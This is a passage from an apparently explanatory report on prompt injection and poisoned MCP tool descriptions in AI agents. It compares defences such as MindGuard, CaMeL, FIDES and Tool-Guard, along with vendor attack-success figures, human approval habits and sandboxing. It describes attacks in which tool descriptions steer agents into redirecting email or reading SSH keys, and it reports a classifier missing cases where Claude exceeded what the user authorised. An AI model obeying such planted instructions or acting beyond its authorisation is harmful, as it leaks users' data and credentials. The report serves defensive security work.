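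Harmful actions are harder to catch when they resemble normal work. In Microsoft's invoice example, a checker would have to recognize that a routine question about one supplier doesn't require thirty invoices. The checker is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to influence it if it reads the same poisoned text as the agent.

### Why tool descriptions are harder

A model has to follow a tool's description to use the tool, so it can't treat the description purely as information, as it often can with a web page. If a description calls for dates with the year first, the model should write them that way. The rule therefore can't be to ignore all instructions from tools. This may be one reason why the models in MCPTox almost never refused.

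A more promising rule is that a description may govern only its own tool. This would stop Invariant Labs' email attack, where the description of a tool for adding numbers changed how the agent sent mail. But it would also block legitimate descriptions, such as one for a payment tool that needs an account number from another tool. And it would miss Kosman's malicious tool, because the only request for the key file was in the name of the tool's own parameter.

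*MindGuard* (2025) proposes defending against poisoned instructions by tracing which parts of the context influenced each tool call. It builds a graph that connects the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls to the new call. Each connection has a weight that estimates how strongly that source influenced the call. The weights come from the model's attention, the internal values that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word.

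One part of the graph traces the choice of tool, and the other traces the values the model filled in. In the email attack, the choice of the email tool would trace back to the user's request, as it should, but the recipient's address would trace back to the description of the adding tool, which the agent never called. *MindGuard* could then block the call and identify the adding tool as the source of the poison.

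This approach doesn't depend on spotting suspicious wording, so it might catch poisoned descriptions that read like ordinary documentation. But a harmless description can also influence a call to another tool, as the payment tool's would, and the system would need some way to decide that this was acceptable. Attention is also an imperfect measure of influence. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally don't reveal its attention values, so a host that uses such a model could not add this defence by itself.

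MCP-Guard works outside the model. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes it as a proxy, a program that sits between the model and the tools and inspects what passes between them. It runs quick checks first, then ones that need more computation. A host can use a proxy with any model, but the proxy's checks don't show why the model made a call. Like the scanners, it can also miss a poisoned description that looks normal.

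Hosts can't rely on their framework to include either kind of defence. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate protection in any framework they tested, and conclude that no layer of the software is responsible for agent security.

### What laboratories report for current models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs public competitions in which people try to plant instructions that agents will obey. It turns successful attacks into a benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

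OpenAI reports results on 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer. With safeguards on, an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no matching figure for Astra without safeguards, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model itself.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes comparable figures that Anthropic published in July for Claude Opus 5. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company.

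Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI and Anthropic report different rates even for the same model. Anthropic's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 20.0% and OpenAI's is 27.0%, although both companies used a Gray Swan benchmark and allowed 15 attempts. They may have used different selections of attacks, or different versions or settings of the model. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's measurements, while Opus 5's is a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, but only a test of both models under the same conditions could confirm it.

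Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, its newest Opus model, on 22 September. The *System Card* (2026) states that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. According to the card's summary, however, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. When users directly asked for something malicious in Claude Code or while the model was controlling a computer, it refused less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Anthropic ran those tests without the safeguards it adds in production.

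Refusing direct requests matters for attacks like the one on Amazon Q, because the destructive prompt would have arrived as the user's request. Training a model to distrust third-party text would not have helped.

Added safeguards make a large difference in some settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Another VentureBeat article reports a much smaller benefit when Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

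The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a 0% attack success rate across 129 scenarios. This is less of a breakthrough than it sounds, because Opus 4.8 had already scored zero on 129 browser environments with safeguards on and step-by-step reasoning off. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 2% in similar ones.

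OpenAI also tested planted text by giving agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, which contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate is not an estimate of how often this happens in normal use.

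Neither company reports a separate result for poisoned tool descriptions. OpenAI says its tests cover instructions in "third-party content" or "untrusted content". A description from an outside MCP server could count as either, but OpenAI doesn't mention descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 divides its tests into tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. Shaikh and Montaruli tested poisoned descriptions, and Anthropic's newest models had the lowest rates there too, which suggests that the training carries over. They did not test Astra, so there is no such evidence for it.

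### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

A low success rate protects users less if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds 3% of the time, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.97. The chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.97 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.22. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 78% of the time:

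1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

Real attempts are rarely independent, because the same attack may never work on a model in one scenario and nearly always work in another. In an extreme case, an attack that always works in three of 100 scenarios and never in the others has an average success rate of 3% after one attempt and still 3% after 50.

Published results fall between these extremes. The table compares them with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

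| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimate is close for a few attempts but far too high for a hundred or more, because by then the attacks have already succeeded in the easy scenarios and only the hard ones are left.

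Attempts may also not be independent because an attacker who sees why one failed can write a better one, making later attempts more likely to succeed. A defender who notices the failures can reduce that likelihood by blocking the attacker.

A poisoned tool may spread the attempts across many people. If 10,000 users connect the same malicious server and the attack works 0.2% of the time, the attacker can expect about 20 victims. That average holds whether or not the attempts are independent. The results are likely to cluster, though, because everyone receives the same tool description. Users with the same model and similar requests will tend to have the same outcome.

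### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence with attacks that existed before it, but a real attacker can study the defence and write an attack to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks designed to beat them. The defences included instructions added to the prompt, specially trained models, and classifiers that filter the input. Two of the 12 were spotlighting and the "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

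The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The defences had stopped the attacks their designers tried, but that was poor evidence that they would stop others.

The researchers had advantages that many criminals lack, including detailed knowledge of the defences and plenty of computing power. They also tested the defences one at a time, while a commercial agent may combine a trained model with several checks. The results show that attackers can succeed more often than a low score against a fixed set of attacks suggests, but they don't mean that 90% of attacks on a current product would succeed.

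The same problem affects the Gray Swan figures. OpenAI took its 1,810 attacks from competitions held no later than April 2026, and it released Astra in September. The competitors could not have adapted their attacks to the finished model, so a skilled attacker could probably exceed 8.5% with the same number of attempts. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, but that attacker combined known techniques, so the figure may not hold for new ones.

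The closest thing to a replication for tool descriptions in 2026 is the automatic rewriting by Dai and colleagues, which usually got past both GPT-5.6 Luna and the detectors. This supports the main finding of *The Attacker Moves Second*, although Luna is one of OpenAI's smaller models and Anthropic considers it less resistant than Sol.

There is still a good case for making models steadily more resistant. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with a 3% success rate would need 50 tries for a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. At a 0.2% success rate, the attacker would need about 760 for the same chance. Many attackers will not put in that much work, and the Nx attacker apparently didn't even test the prompts beforehand. Each failed attempt on a real target also gives somebody a chance to notice the attack, particularly if the agent tells the user what it found.

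The extra effort is smaller for an attacker who can practise in private. Anyone can rent access to most commercial models, set up a copy of the target's tools and rewrite a tool description until the attack works, perhaps with a method like MCP-ITP. The victim would see only the final version. Practice helps less when the attacker doesn't know which model, tools or extra checks the victim uses, which is an argument for combining defences and not publishing every detail of them.

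Progress has also been uneven. VentureBeat's browser figures improved with each model generation it compared, but the blogger cozypet, citing the summary of Anthropic's report, writes that Opus 4.8 without safeguards was less resistant to prompt injection overall than Opus 4.7. A company that relies on the model alone could therefore become more vulnerable when it upgrades. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. This is the main argument for adding defences that work even when a prompt injection succeeds against the model.

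## What limits the damage once an agent has been misled?

Even the most resistant models obey some poisoned text, but a tool call does nothing until the host runs it. Before that, a person can refuse the call or a program can check it against a fixed rule. The call can also fail if the agent lacks access to the required file or account. These limits mattered in Lee and colleagues' tests of tools offered by websites. With defences on, agents still called the attacker's tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

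### Do approval prompts work?

An approval prompt stops a harmful call only if it shows the harmful part and the user reads it. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, Cursor's prompt cut off the input before the stolen SSH key. Even a prompt that shows a whole command may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, cites a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". A user who approves this seemingly routine installation step is approving whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports.

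*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different products show users when asking them to approve an action. At one extreme, ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus by default ask for approval without giving any context. At the other, Claude Code shows a proposed file edit in full, with the old and new text. This works well for edits, but shell commands have no equally clear preview.

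Users also approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, though, because most of the commands are harmless.

An experiment in the same post provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

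The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than developers protecting their own files. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, since it was about to replace these prompts. But none of this easily explains why the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

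*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents' code may have improved over the same period, so this is less direct evidence of habituation than the experiment with testers.

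### Why developers turn approvals off

A long session can produce hundreds of permission prompts, and many developers would rather accept the risk than answer them. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting often called "YOLO mode". Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

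Others make exceptions that have nearly the same effect. Almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that pre-approves certain shell commands. Most of these rules cover a program such as Python, which can run any code the agent writes. A developer who approves all Python commands to avoid interruptions during tests has also approved a Python script that uploads the SSH key.

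*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* concluded in May 2026 that every method in commercial use for reducing approval prompts either widened what the host trusts or depended on a correctly configured sandbox. It rated asking the user only about risky actions as more promising, but found no product that did this. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on individual and team plans in August, comes close. A classifier decides whether each potentially risky action can go ahead. If it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

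The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Text planted in a web page therefore can't influence it directly. But the classifier also can't trace where a value came from. If the user asks to email Bob without giving his address, it can't distinguish an address the agent took from a contact list from one it took from a poisoned tool description.

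The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the commands used in the experiment with testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well auto mode itself works, because Anthropic's latest models obeyed only 0.09% of the attacks even with permission checks bypassed.

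### What the agent can reach

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. A coding agent running under the developer's account usually has far more, including SSH keys, saved AWS profiles, GitHub and npm tokens, and any passwords in environment variables. The Nx malware and Tenet's fake error reports exploited this kind of access.

A sandbox can prevent much of the damage. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it can read, and one that can change files anywhere could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

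A sandbox restricts only the parts of the agent that run inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run directly on the developer's machine. All of these can run inside a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files.

The table compares three set-ups in which the agent has obeyed a planted instruction and nobody has refused the tool call. The container holds the project folder but no credentials, and it can connect only to approved addresses.

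| What the attacker wants | Agent in the developer's account | Only shell commands sandboxed | Whole agent in a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the SSH key with a shell command | Works | Fails if the settings exclude the key's folder | Fails, because the key isn't there |
| Have a local MCP server read the SSH key | Works | Works | Fails, because the key isn't there |
| Upload the project's code to an unknown site from the shell | Works | Fails if the settings exclude the site | Fails |
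| Send the project's code to a connected remote MCP server | Works | Works | Works if the server's address is approved |
| Add malicious code to the project | Works | Works if the folder is writable | Works if the folder is writable |

An agent in a container without credentials is less useful because it can't push code to GitHub or deploy anything. The developer can give it a token for the job, ideally one that works for a single repository and expires soon, but the agent may still misuse that token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

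A sandbox would not have stopped the email redirection that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because the agent needed access to the email server. Restricting the email tool itself would work better, for example by letting it write drafts but not send them.

Government advice in 2026 also emphasises limited access. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber defence agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 30 April and 1 May respectively. Their partners on the guidance included agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to TechInformed, the agencies warn organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advise starting with low-risk tasks.

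According to the guidance quoted by TinyFish, organisations should prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. For a coding agent, this might mean letting it propose changes in a pull request, which a maintainer can reject, but not delete cloud storage. That restriction would have helped against the Amazon Q prompt even if the attacker's code had worked and the model had followed the prompt.

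### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple way to decide how much access is too much. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

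The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its last property also covers agents that can delete or alter things without sending anything out.

Meta's example is an assistant that has all three properties because it reads email from strangers, has access to the user's private messages, and sends replies. A spam email could contain instructions to forward private messages to the attacker. The developer can remove the first property by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or the second by running it on an account with no private data. The developer can restrict the third by letting it send only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

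Accepting mail only from trusted senders doesn't protect against a poisoned tool description, because the attacker's instruction isn't in the mail. A fixed list of recipients still prevents the agent from emailing the attacker, however the instruction reached it, because the attacker's address isn't on the list.

Meta's examples of untrusted input are emails and web content, though it warns that "blindly connecting agents to new tools can be a recipe for disaster". Tool descriptions from outside MCP servers should also count as untrusted input. If they do, an email assistant with a single outside tool can already have all three properties. Meta requires supervision for such an agent, by human approval or some other reliable check. It acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, and the experiment with testers suggests they often would.

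### Keeping planted text away from the planner

Some researchers have redesigned the agent so that the model choosing its actions never reads untrusted text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to do this, at least in part. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

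| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can't react to them either |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
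| Dual LLM | A planner with tools passes on text it can't see, and a "quarantined" model without tools reads it | Corrupt the text that the planner passes on |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls the tools and the quarantined models | Change the content of a call |
| Context minimisation | The host removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

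The best-known example of "code then execute" is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a user who asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe:

1. The planner reads the request and writes a short program. The program fetches today's calendar, has another model format it, and emails the result to John Doe's address.
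2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the calendar and stores the text in a variable, without showing it to the planner.
3. A model without tools formats the text. If a calendar entry contains planted instructions, this model may obey them, but it can only produce different text.
4. The software sends the text to the address the planner wrote in the first step.

An attacker who can edit the calendar could make the email say almost anything but couldn't change the recipient or add another tool call. CaMeL also labels data by its source and permitted readers, so the software can check a tool call against a security policy before running it.

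Defences of this kind make agents less flexible. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return, so the agent can't read a to-do list and then decide which tools each item needs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these defences, including CaMeL, reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks set in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace.

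### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which gives the planner more freedom. The planner may read untrusted text, but the host then restricts what it can do. The host attaches two labels to every piece of data and updates them as the agent works.

The first label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything produced from both kinds is untrusted:

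T ⊔ U = U

The second label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Bob and Cleo may read one document and Bob, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cleo may read a summary of both:

{Ana, Bob, Cleo} ∩ {Bob, Cleo, Dev} = {Bob, Cleo}

Before running a tool call, the host can apply two rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and data may be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. These checks are ordinary code, so persuasive wording has no effect on them.

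FIDES also stores untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, so that the planner's context stays trusted for as long as possible. When the planner needs information from a variable, it can query a quarantined model for a restricted answer. For example, if the query is whether an email requests a meeting, the quarantined model can return only true or false. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but couldn't fit an instruction into it.

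Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on, after the researchers excluded three that the benchmark had miscounted as successes. The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
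|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the tasks failed because the host blocked them as intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the host blocks the payment. The rule can't distinguish such a task from an attack, because in both cases the agent acts on instructions in a file. Other failures came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

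The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would appear. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know this. It would have to risk missing a vulnerable field or mark more fields as untrusted, which would further reduce the number of tasks the agent completes.

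Kolluri and colleagues argue that these completion rates make FIDES look worse than it is. The ordinary agent is scored as if somebody approves every action, while FIDES is scored as if nobody is available to approve any. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed on the tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48, while FIDES needed about 19 because it asked only when a call broke a rule.

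The researchers' own agent, PRUDENTIA, adds a planner that is given the rules and chooses steps meant to avoid breaking them. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES completed 75.7%. With o3-mini and no approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1%, FIDES 50.1% and the ordinary agent 24.3%.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text as trustworthy. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort but makes a mistake more damaging, because the agent trusts an instruction planted in an endorsed email as much as one from the user.

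Kolluri and colleagues also assume that users reject every harmful action they are asked to approve, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of them. Fewer prompts may make users more attentive, but the PRUDENTIA experiments could not test this because they included no human reviewers.

### The redirected email, with labels

Suppose a user asks an agent built like FIDES to summarise their last three emails and send the summary to bob@example.com. One of the emails contains a planted claim that all messages must go to a different address.

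1. The planner calls the tool that reads email. The host labels the text untrusted, stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner has the quarantined model summarise the variable. The host labels the summary untrusted as well.
3. The planner writes a call that sends the summary to Bob's address.
4. The host checks that the decision to send and the recipient's address both came from trusted text. The body may be untrusted, so the host runs the call.

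The attacker might corrupt the summary, but Bob still receives it. If the planner had opened the variable and read the emails itself, its context would have become untrusted, and the host would have blocked the email or asked the user.

Now suppose the same claim is in the description of a tool for adding numbers, as in Invariant Labs' experiment. The planner reads this description before it writes its first call. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, and FIDES labels them that way. If the planner obeys and writes the attacker's address, the host finds that only trusted text influenced the decision and sends the summary to the attacker.

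The rule about permitted readers might still stop the email, because the attacker isn't allowed to read the user's mail. But this works only if the host requires a call to pass both rules. In the experiments by Kolluri and colleagues, a tool that sends data out had to satisfy only one of the two, so a call from a supposedly trusted context would pass. FIDES also treats the user's own messages as public by default, so if the user had dictated the email instead of asking for a summary of private mail, even requiring both rules wouldn't have stopped it from going to the attacker.

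### What the designs assume about tool descriptions

Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning from the attacks that PRUDENTIA is meant to stop. They say that PRUDENTIA, like FIDES and CaMeL, assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trusted and only outside data is hostile. PRUDENTIA even passes its security rules to the planner through the tool descriptions, although separate code enforces them.

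Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also focus on data that the agent processes. In the "plan then execute" pattern, the model commits to a plan before it sees untrusted data, but a poisoned tool description would already have influenced the plan. An action selector avoids this if the developer writes every action and its description, which isn't the case when an agent accepts tools from external MCP servers.

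In the formal model behind FIDES, a model's output already inherits the labels of both the conversation and the tool definitions, so a host could relabel descriptions from outside servers as untrusted. But the planner's context would then be untrusted from the start, and every consequential action would need approval under the first rule.

### Planning with some of the tools hidden

In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for this problem. They first tested five existing defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the planner. These included telling the model to ignore suspicious text, removing tools that the task doesn't need, and DRIFT and Progent, two systems that restrict tool use with security policies. CaMeL and FIDES were not among the five. For the test, they poisoned the descriptions of about 40% of the tools, choosing ones that agents rarely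 use. The existing defences helped somewhat, but attack success rates remained relatively high.

The Tool-Guard system stops one tool's description from influencing how the agent uses another. In its developers' example, a user asks to move $5,000 between two accounts. The description of an account backup tool falsely claims that the agent must first email the account details to the attacker's address.

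1. The planner sees all the tools and proposes the email.
2. Before running the call, Tool-Guard checks whether it fits the user's request and whether its values come from that request or from earlier tool results. The email fails, so Tool-Guard moves the email tool to a separate list.
3. Tool-Guard asks the planner for the next step twice, once with only the email tool visible and once with only the others.
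4. With only the email tool visible, the planner no longer sees the poisoned description and has no reason to send anything. With the other tools visible, it can't send email, so it continues with the transfer.

The email tool stays available. If the user later asks for a receipt by email, the planner can write it without the backup tool's description in its context. Shi and colleagues report that Tool-Guard reduced attack success to a negligible level, even for attacks adapted to it, and used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an agent without a defence.

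The check in the second step should also catch the redirected email, since the attacker's address appears in neither the user's request nor an earlier result. The check may be easier to evade if a malicious server also returns the address in a tool result, because the address would then appear to come from a legitimate source. Separating the tools can't protect against a tool whose own description contains excessive requests, like the adding tool with its sidenote. In that case, Tool-Guard has to rely on its check that each call fits the user's request.

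Limits on data flow would work better against attacks in which the poisoned tool itself collects the data. Lee and colleagues recommend that outside tools not receive sensitive data by default. In Microsoft's invoice example, a host that released data only to permitted readers could keep the summary of unpaid invoices from reaching the outside server, even after the planner had followed the poisoned description. Someone at the company would first have to label the invoices as off limits to that server, while still letting it receive the one account number it needs to check.
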